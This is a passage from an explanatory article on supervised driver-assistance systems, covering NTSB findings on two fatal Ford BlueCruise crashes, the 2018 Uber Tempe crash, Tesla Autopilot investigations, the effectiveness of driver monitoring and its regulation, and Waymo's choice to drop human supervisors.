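On the evening of February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the center lane. Its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit, but investigators could not determine why he had stopped. Street lights lit the road, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet away, which gave the Ford about 12 seconds at 75 mph. A driver farther ahead had seen the Honda and changed lanes. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

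The Ford had alerted its driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and spent the rest of the time looking at the navigation screen. If he braked as hard as in the earlier example of a stopped car, he would have had to start braking about 2.4 seconds before the impact to stop in time, and only the first glance came before then. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

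The car gave no alert in those five seconds because its timer restarted whenever the camera detected the driver looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. The car rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford driven by a 23-year-old woman hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The crash killed both the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She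 had also used cannabis.

Twenty-six seconds before the impact, the car warned the driver to look at the road. For the last five seconds, its monitoring system recorded her eyes on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a picture from the driver-facing camera shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver sit in the same model with the same posture and a phone in the same position. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking through the windshield. The camera could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the glass.

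Her speed also left her little time. With a clear view, the stopped cars would have been visible from at least 524 feet away. From that point, a driver going 71 mph had about 2.8 seconds to start braking hard and still stop in time, compared with about 6.5 seconds at 45 mph. She may have had less time, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her could have been hiding the stopped cars before it swerved around them. The Genesis driver missed them but lost control and hit the barriers.

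The Ford's recording from Philadelphia shows why emergency braking did not help. The system first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away. Its confidence was 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and braking required a 5. It requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. In San Antonio, the equivalent recorder saved nothing, but other recorders show that the car never requested emergency braking.

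Even late braking could have saved a life in the San Antonio crash. The NTSB calculates that if the car had started emergency braking 146 feet before the Honda, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. The NTSB cites a study that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph. Starting in September 2029, a US rule will require emergency braking in most new cars to avoid stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to at least activate at up to 90 mph.

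These crashes illustrate the covariance between λ and m described earlier. On a dark, nearly empty highway, a driver does not expect a stopped car and has few visual cues that it isn't moving. The sensors have trouble with the same situation, and higher speed leaves both with less time to respond. The drivers' phone and screen use made them even less likely to react in time.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's distraction, likely by the navigation system, which stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to her distraction, likely by a phone, which also stemmed from overreliance. The contributing causes were her speed and a design that let BlueCruise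 drive that fast in a work zone.

The evidence of overreliance is weaker for the Philadelphia crash. Investigators did not interview the driver or establish how well she knew BlueCruise, and a drunk driver holding a phone at 72 mph might well have crashed without the system. By contrast, the San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and he seemed to understand the system.

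KVIA, a Texas television station, quotes Ford as saying the NTSB found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." Shepardson reports that Ford also said one of the drivers was drunk and promised to seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations. Except for the recorder that saved no data in San Antonio, Ford's statement about equipment is consistent with the NTSB's account. The cars mostly worked as designed, but the design relied on drivers to notice stopped cars, and the system classified two distracted drivers as attentive. NHTSA said it had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

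### A paid supervisor in Tempe

Professional supervisors can fail in much the same way. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own prototype system, which was designed to drive the car along an 11.2-mile test route. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the sequence of events.

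| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down toward her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg but never identifies her as a pedestrian or predicts her path correctly |
| 1.2 s | The system determines that a collision is imminent and that it can't brake hard enough to avoid it |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |
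| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber had ruled out emergency braking that would only make a collision less severe, so with 1.2 seconds left before impact, the system relied on the operator to respond. That is less than half the average takeover time in the studies discussed earlier. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact, because someone watching the road would not have had to wait for the handover.

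Uber had also weakened the automation and the supervision. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations with those features on, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 runs, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. Switching off the Volvo's features raised λ, and the weaker supervision probably raised m.

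The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and said Uber's poor safety culture led to several contributing causes. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety features available again, brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

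The operator had been supervising for only about 19 minutes on this trip and was on her second lap of the route. She stopped watching even though she was paid to do it, and the familiar roads may have made the job seem less necessary.

### Hazards in plain view

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) on its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot covers 956 crashes reported through August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. The agency excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot being off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In another 145, the Tesla lost control on a wet or otherwise slippery road, and in 111 the driver had apparently switched off the automated steering unintentionally.

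NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Most drivers used little of that time to brake or steer. In 135 crashes with usable data, 82 percent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78 percent did not steer or steered equally late. In 2022, NHTSA had found the same pattern in 16 crashes involving emergency and road maintenance vehicles. Where video was available, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, far too late to prompt the driver to take over.

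NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, even though they had met Autopilot's requirements for driver attention. That conclusion is hard to dispute when a hazard was visible for ten seconds, but it is less certain for the 50 crashes in which the hazard was visible for less than five. On the Volvo test track, many drivers who hit the object had been looking toward it and expected the car to act. Investigators can't use late braking alone to distinguish such a driver from one who was looking at a phone. If they treat every late response as inattention, they will underestimate m1, the miss probability for an attentive driver.

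In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to improve Autopilot's warnings and controls. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, describing a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

The agency has since investigated Tesla's FSD. Emirates 24|7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that in March 2026 the agency escalated its investigation of crashes in poor visibility, which covers 3.2 million cars. Another investigation, opened in late 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while driving themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

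### When the driver causes the crash

The 111 accidental overrides are a different kind of failure. If a driver turned the wheel with enough force, Autopilot's steering switched off but its cruise control stayed on. A driver who did this by accident could be in a car that kept its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA analyzed 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

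Such a crash counts toward h, the human-caused crash rate, if the automation would otherwise have stayed in its lane, but the design still contributed to it. In the competing systems that NHTSA tested, lane centering paused when the driver adjusted the steering and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off. A carmaker can therefore reduce h without making drivers more careful.

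In a more extreme case, in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was traveling along a residential street with a 30 mph limit. It went straight through a junction where it had to turn right and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software, FSD, was on, according to Fortune (2026). The NTSB has preliminarily found that it was on, but that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1, Covering Katy reports.

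The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. If FSD would have made the turn, the crash belongs in h. But people also press the wrong pedal in ordinary cars, so the crash would count against supervised automation in particular only if supervising made such mistakes more common. That is possible, since a driver who hasn't been using the pedals may be less sure where their feet are, but one crash can't show whether it happens.

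### The catches that leave no crash to investigate

When a driver looks up in time and brakes for a stopped car, there is usually nothing to investigate. Crash files therefore contain the failures that drivers missed but hardly any of those they caught, and calculating m requires both.

Suppose that two fleets each have 109 crashes over the same distance, and that investigators examine every one.

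| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with an inattentive driver | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes with an attentive driver | 9 | 9 |
| Critical failures that drivers caught | 891 | 9,891 |
| Miss probability, m | 10.9% | 1.1% |

The investigators would find an inattentive driver in 92 percent of the crashes in either fleet, and they could not tell the fleets apart from the crash files. But fleet B's automation fails ten times as often as fleet A's, and its drivers are much better at catching the failures. If everyone stopped supervising, fleet A would crash about 9 times as often as before and fleet B about 92 times as often.

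The 92 percent figure also greatly overstates how often drivers are inattentive. If inattentive drivers miss every failure, fleet A's drivers are inattentive during 10 percent of critical failures and fleet B's during 1 percent. NHTSA's finding that hazards were often visible for five seconds or more has the same limitation, because it covers only drivers who crashed and leaves out the many who may have responded to similar hazards in time.

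Investigators don't learn of every crash either. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Its cars did not automatically send the company an alert when an airbag deployed during BlueCruise use. From July 2021 through December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the industry's total. The difference partly reflects Tesla's better reporting, since it learned of most of its crashes through data its cars sent automatically. But Tesla mostly receives such data only when airbags or similar devices deploy, which NHTSA says happens in 18 percent of police-reported crashes.

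The crashes that get the closest study are unusually severe. The NTSB is much more likely to report on a highway crash into a stopped car than on a scrape in a parking lot, even if drivers miss far more of the automation's errors while parking. The 58 incidents in NHTSA's traffic-law investigation are a little closer to a record of the automation's errors, since many apparently did not end in a crash. But they include only errors that someone noticed and reported.

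The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require that cars with Level 2 systems automatically notify their manufacturers of serious crashes and record what the automation was doing. Those changes would give a more complete count of crashes in which the driver failed to correct the automation's error, but would still leave out the times a driver intervened and prevented a crash.

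## Keeping the supervisor effective, or doing without one

Carmakers rely mainly on driver monitoring to keep supervisors attentive. A monitoring system has to infer attention from something a sensor can measure, and then get the driver to respond.

### How a car checks on its driver

The simplest systems use a torque sensor in the steering column, which registers the slight turning force of a hand on the wheel. The sensor can't distinguish a hand from a knee or a hanging weight, and it may not register a driver who is watching the road with a light grip. Touch sensors in the rim are better at detecting a light grip. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

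A driver-facing camera usually works in infrared light, so it can track the driver's head and eyes at night. Software then sorts the direction of gaze into zones. In Ford's BlueCruise, only looking at the windshield counts as attentive, according to the NTSB. Looking at a screen, a side window or the footwell starts a timer.

After five seconds, BlueCruise shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert that the driver can feel. Then it brakes, either to about 6 mph or, if it can't detect the lane lines, to a full stop.

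IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) recommends a similar sequence, but adds short, hard-to-ignore pulses of braking before the stop and hazard lights during it. It also recommends locking drivers out of the system for the rest of the trip if they let the sequence reach the stop or set off too many reminders. The lockout gives drivers who are awake a reason to respond earlier.

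An older United Nations rule on steering, Regulation 79, is much more lenient. The driver gets a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a sound after 30, and the assisted steering switches off after 60, according to *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the UK transport department. At 70 mph, the car covers more than a mile in that minute. If the driver has passed out, nobody is steering once the system switches off, which is why IIHS wants the car to stop instead.

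Stopping can also be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two nighttime crashes in October 2025 in which other vehicles hit Teslas that had stopped in freeway lanes with driver assistance on. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla redacted the crash narratives, so the public doesn't know whether the cars had stopped because the driver was unresponsive or for some other reason. IIHS would prefer a car that can move onto the shoulder before stopping.

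### What monitoring does to the crash rate

In the running example, the car goes about 9,200 miles between crashes if 10 percent of critical failures meet an inattentive driver, who misses them all. Now suppose that monitoring restores the driver's attention in time in 80 percent of those cases. Only 2 percent of failures then meet an inattentive driver, so

m = 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0298

and the distance between crashes rises to about 33,600 miles.

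| Lapses that monitoring corrects in time | Failures that still meet an inattentive driver | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | about 9,200 |
| 50% | 5% | about 16,800 |
| 80% | 2% | about 33,600 |
| 95% | 0.5% | about 66,900 |
| All | 0% | 100,000 |

Monitoring that works four times out of five more than triples the distance between crashes, but the car still crashes about three times as often as it would with a driver who never looked away. The 2 percent of failures that still occur while the driver is looking away cause about two-thirds of the crashes.

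Even perfect monitoring can't help with failures that drivers miss even when attentive. If attentive drivers miss 2.35 percent of failures, as in the earlier example with a few difficult failures, correcting 80 percent of lapses gives about 23,200 miles per crash instead of 33,600.

Drivers may also look away more because they count on the reminders, as the Tesla drivers in the month-long study seemed to. If monitoring corrects 80 percent of lapses, drivers' underlying inattention would have to rise from 10 to 50 percent to cancel the whole benefit. That is a large increase, so monitoring this effective would probably still help.

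### How well the systems work in tests

The 80 percent is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) measured how long drivers can look away before the car warns them. Four researchers took turns driving four cars behind a lead car on a California toll road, with their hands off the wheel and their eyes on a marker near the bottom of the wheel or on the center console. A colleague in the passenger seat watched the road. The Cadillac Escalade and Subaru Forester monitored the driver with cameras, while the Hyundai Santa Fe and 2020 Tesla Model 3 did so through the steering wheel.

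The camera systems gave a warning after 5 to 8 seconds on average, about 50 seconds sooner than the steering-wheel systems. The Tesla gave its warnings after 37 to 39 seconds every time, while the Hyundai took from less than 20 seconds to about two minutes. Darkness made no notable difference, but low sun on the driver's face slightly delayed the camera systems' warnings when the driver looked down without lowering their head.

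AAA's headline result, that drivers spent about five times as much of their time engaged when cameras monitored them, follows almost entirely from these delays. The researchers looked at the road for about five seconds after each warning and then looked away again. A driver who does this is engaged for 5 of every 11 seconds, or 45 percent of the time, if the warning comes after 6 seconds, but only 8 percent of the time if it comes after 56 seconds. Real drivers don't look away on a schedule, so these percentages are useful for comparing the warning systems but not for predicting how attentive owners will be.

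The benefit of a faster warning depends on how long drivers look away. If a driver's lapses would each last 30 seconds, a warning after 6 seconds that gets the driver to look up one second later cuts the inattentive time by 77 percent, close to the 80 percent in the example. A system that waits 56 seconds never warns this driver. Neither system responds to repeated four-second glances at a phone, even though a failure can become a crash in that time.

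AAA's researchers then tried to avoid warnings by occasionally moving their eyes, heads or hands, without using any devices. They stayed disengaged for more than five minutes at a time (about six miles at 65 mph) with the steering-wheel systems and more than two minutes (about two miles) with the cameras. They found the cameras harder to evade, and the effort required may put some people off, but owners have much more time to practice than the researchers did.

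IIHS began rating such safeguards in 2024. Its tests check how accurately a car tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it notices that the driver is holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool it. Of the first 14 systems, 11 rated poor, two marginal and one, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organization, also rates them, and NTSB notes that the two groups disagreed about some cars. Both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other systems, but most of those systems did badly, so the comparison doesn't show that BlueCruise's safeguards are good. The ratings show which safeguards a car has, but measuring how much each one lowers m would require crash or intervention data.

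### What the sensors miss

The NTSB's reconstruction of the Philadelphia crash showed that a driver-monitoring system can mistake a driver looking at a phone at the top of the steering wheel for one looking at the road. Koopman mentions that sunglasses can also block gaze tracking. Engineers can reduce both problems by using better cameras or by warning the driver whenever the camera can't see the driver's eyes.

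Alcohol is harder to detect because a drunk driver may look straight ahead. BlueCruise's camera system detects distraction but not drowsiness or impairment. Ford's separate drowsiness warning analyzes how the driver steers, so it can't be used while the automation is steering. Koopman describes an apparent trend of people buying advanced Level 2 cars to get home after drinking, some of whom believe this is safer. Those drivers may use the automation when they are least able to supervise it, which raises m for the trips where a good supervisor matters most.

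A driver can also watch the road while thinking about something else. Drivers busy with a mental task tend to look straight ahead more than usual, so a camera may rate them as especially attentive. After reviewing the research and interviewing suppliers, Carsten and colleagues found it somewhat doubtful that current systems can reliably detect inattention. They also doubted that British drivers would respond properly to the systems' prompts.

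Suppose that in 4 of every 10 failures that meet an inattentive driver, the driver's eyes are on the road, which monitoring doesn't detect, and that monitoring corrects 80 percent of the other 6. Then the share of failures that meet an inattentive driver falls from 10 percent to 5.2 percent, and the car goes about 16,300 miles between crashes instead of 33,600. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a daydreaming driver will notice many hazards that a driver looking at a phone would miss.

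### What the rules require

UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver control assistance systems. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, these provide sustained assistance with the car's motion while the driver remains responsible, monitors the surroundings and intervenes when necessary. The car must monitor the driver for signs of disengagement, escalate its warnings, and stop if the driver doesn't respond.

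The European Union separately requires new cars to have a camera-based or similar system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not the automation is on. The rule has covered new models since 2024 and all new vehicles since July 2026.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for European car buyers, sets stricter requirements for its top scores. According to the NTSB, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. That total resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds, so the San Antonio driver's 0.4-second glances would not have reset it. The car must also detect a phone held in certain positions on the wheel, but the highest of these is just below the driver's view through the windshield, so a phone held higher might escape detection.

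The United States has no equivalent, and each carmaker sets its own thresholds. In letters sent in April, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, detects whether the driver is looking at the road or at an object in front of it, and times its warnings to minimize how long the driver looks away. It also repeated an earlier request that all new vehicles have technology to prevent or limit alcohol-impaired driving.

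The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can handle. It also wants Ford to require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on and to limit speeding. The NTSB can't enforce these recommendations. It first asked for monitoring standards after Walter Huang's death, and NHTSA is still doing research. Shepardson reports that NHTSA will review the new recommendations.

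### Europe's decision on Tesla

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 after 18 months of assessment. The approval relied partly on Article 39, an EU procedure for technology that existing rules don't fully cover. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, says some exemptions were necessary because the rules are written for separate functions, whereas Tesla's software works as a single system.

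RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 RDW test runs and data from 1.8 million kilometers of European driving. It concludes that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because of the "continuous and strict monitoring" of the driver. That reasoning depends on keeping m low.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands with the system, "without any relevant incidents," according to RDW. If a "relevant incident" is a serious crash that the system should have avoided, the record rules out a rate above about one per 5 million miles with 95 percent confidence. But RDW doesn't define the term, and it sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. It did increase required reporting from yearly to monthly.

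The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an advocacy group, objects to both Tesla's driver assistance system and the procedure for approving it in Europe. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that the system appears to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171, which already seriously concerned the group. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warns that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one country's approval. Hands-off systems from BMW and Ford already have approval for European motorways.

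EU countries may vote on December 15 on whether to authorize Tesla's assisted driving technology across the EU. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, previously one of the main critics, will vote in favor. Tesla has tightened the driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers can now set it to exceed the speed limit by at most 10 percent, down from 50. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If the vote fails, the national approvals become invalid. The Dutch approval would lapse after six months, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*.

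Neither outcome would reveal much about the American version. RDW stresses in its *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* that the American and European versions are not comparable.

### The carmakers' case for looser monitoring

Ford defends its current design as comparable to other companies' systems, according to CarPro's *NTSB cites driver inattention in BlueCruise fatal crashes*. Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that Ford customers have driven a billion miles hands-free and quotes a manager who is pleased that BlueCruise is becoming a "daily-use tool." According to the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy sees these systems as conveniences that do little for safety. If she is right, getting more people to use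 them is little reason to accept weaker monitoring.

One argument for looser monitoring is that strict systems produce more false warnings. Suppose a camera checks the driver every 10 seconds, and the driver is attentive 90 percent of the time. If 2 percent of the checks on an attentive driver trigger a warning, the driver gets six or seven false warnings an hour. People learn to ignore warnings that are often wrong, and some will stop using the system.

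A stronger argument, which Elon Musk has made, is that drivers who want to text switch Full Self-Driving off to avoid its warnings and then text while driving manually. Whether looser monitoring would help these drivers depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose people who text while driving manually crash once per 10,000 miles. With the running example's automation, they would crash once per 1,000 miles if they texted without watching the road, so switching it off is safer. If the automation failed only once per 100,000 miles, they would be ten times safer leaving it on.

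Looser monitoring would also lead some people to text who would otherwise have watched the road. With the better automation, each mile of texting that moves from manual driving to the system prevents about nine times as many crashes as each mile of new texting causes. Loosening the rules would therefore reduce crashes unless it added more than about nine miles of new texting for each mile it moved from manual driving. To make this case convincingly, Tesla would need to show how often its automation fails without a supervisor and how drivers respond to fewer warnings.

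### Limiting what the system does

A carmaker can also avoid relying on the driver where the automation is weak. Ford, for example, limits hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways. The hands-on version works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

In the earlier example with easy and hard roads, a tenth of the miles accounted for half of the critical failures. If the system were unavailable on those miles, it would fail once per 1,800 miles on the remaining roads. With the driver inattentive during 10 percent of failures, the car would go about 16,500 miles between crashes on those roads, compared with 9,200 on all roads. However, the driver would have to drive the hard miles manually and would sometimes crash there. Easy roads also still have hazards. Both Fords hit stopped cars on highways where Ford allowed hands-free driving.

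Drivers understand some limits of automation more easily than others. Koopman says a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because drivers of the second car know they must handle traffic lights themselves. For limits that are a matter of degree, such as fog or worn lane markings, he wants the car to detect the problem and hand over control in an orderly way.

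Another option is to leave the driver more to do. IIHS recommends that Level 2 cars not change lanes or overtake without the driver's input, and that drivers be able to adjust the steering without switching the system off. This is a form of the shared control discussed earlier. The NTSB cites research suggesting that drivers stay more engaged when the car follows the center of the lane less precisely, though the benefit is limited to hands-on systems. The drawback is a less relaxing product. IIHS also warns carmakers against adopting only some of its recommendations, because that could make a system more dangerous.

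### Giving the driver time

Level 3 systems ask the driver to take over instead of relying on them to notice a problem. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, the car normally has to give the driver at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The automation must handle anything that happens in that time, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 313 meters.

The arithmetic is the same as for inattention, except that it depends on the share of failures that come without a timely warning. Suppose drivers miss 1 percent of takeover requests, and a silent failure always ends in a crash because nobody is watching. With one critical failure per 1,000 miles, the car goes about 50,000 miles between crashes if 1 percent of failures are silent, but only about 9,200 if 10 percent are. Level 3 therefore works well only if the car is very good at detecting its own failures.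 A driver who ignores a request is less of a problem, because the car can stop.

Carmakers have dealt with this by limiting Level 3 to easy conditions. Mercedes-Benz's first US system worked only in freeway traffic at up to 40 mph. The driver also has to stay awake and in the seat, so the car still needs a monitoring system. Ford plans to launch a Level 3 system in 2028, according to ArcaMax.

### Sharing a supervisor among several cars

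A fleet operator can move the supervisor to an office and have one person watch several cars. Koopman gives the example of a remote supervisor watching ten robotaxis, which a company might still call Level 2 to avoid the stricter rules for autonomous vehicles. If this person divides their attention evenly, each car has an attentive supervisor a tenth of the time. In the running example, each car would then crash about every 1,100 miles, hardly better than with no supervisor. Even an attentive remote supervisor has to rely on a delayed video feed.

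Sharing a supervisor among several cars makes more sense if the cars drive themselves, stop safely when they are unsure, and then ask for help. The supervisor no longer has to notice failures, but the cars may have to wait. If ten cars each need a minute of help once an hour, about one request in seven will come while the supervisor is busy with another car. More staff would shorten the wait, unless many cars need help at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some of the stopped cars added to the congestion.

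Remote help can also cause crashes, as it did with Tesla's robotaxis.

### Google's decision to remove the supervisor

Google's self-driving car project, later Waymo, considered selling a freeway driving system that a driver would supervise. In 2012 it lent cars to employees for their commutes. The employees promised to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. The videos soon showed one employee turning around to look for a laptop in the back seat while the car was going 65 mph. In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that others had put on makeup, used their phones or fallen asleep.

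Google concluded that people trust the technology too quickly once they see it work, and decided to build cars that need no driver. It didn't publish how often its employees looked away, so the tests can't be used to estimate m. The tests did show that promising to pay attention and being recorded weren't enough to keep employees watching the road, at least when the camera gave no warnings.

The decision slowed deployment. Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. A company that removes the supervisor needs automation that is at least as good alone as the supervised automation and its supervisor were together. In the running example, the automation would have to fail about 9 times less often to match a pair with 10 percent inattention, 34 times less often to match the same pair with good monitoring, and 100 times less often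 to match a pair whose driver never looks away. Waymo still depended on supervisors during years of testing, though they were trained operators, not customers.
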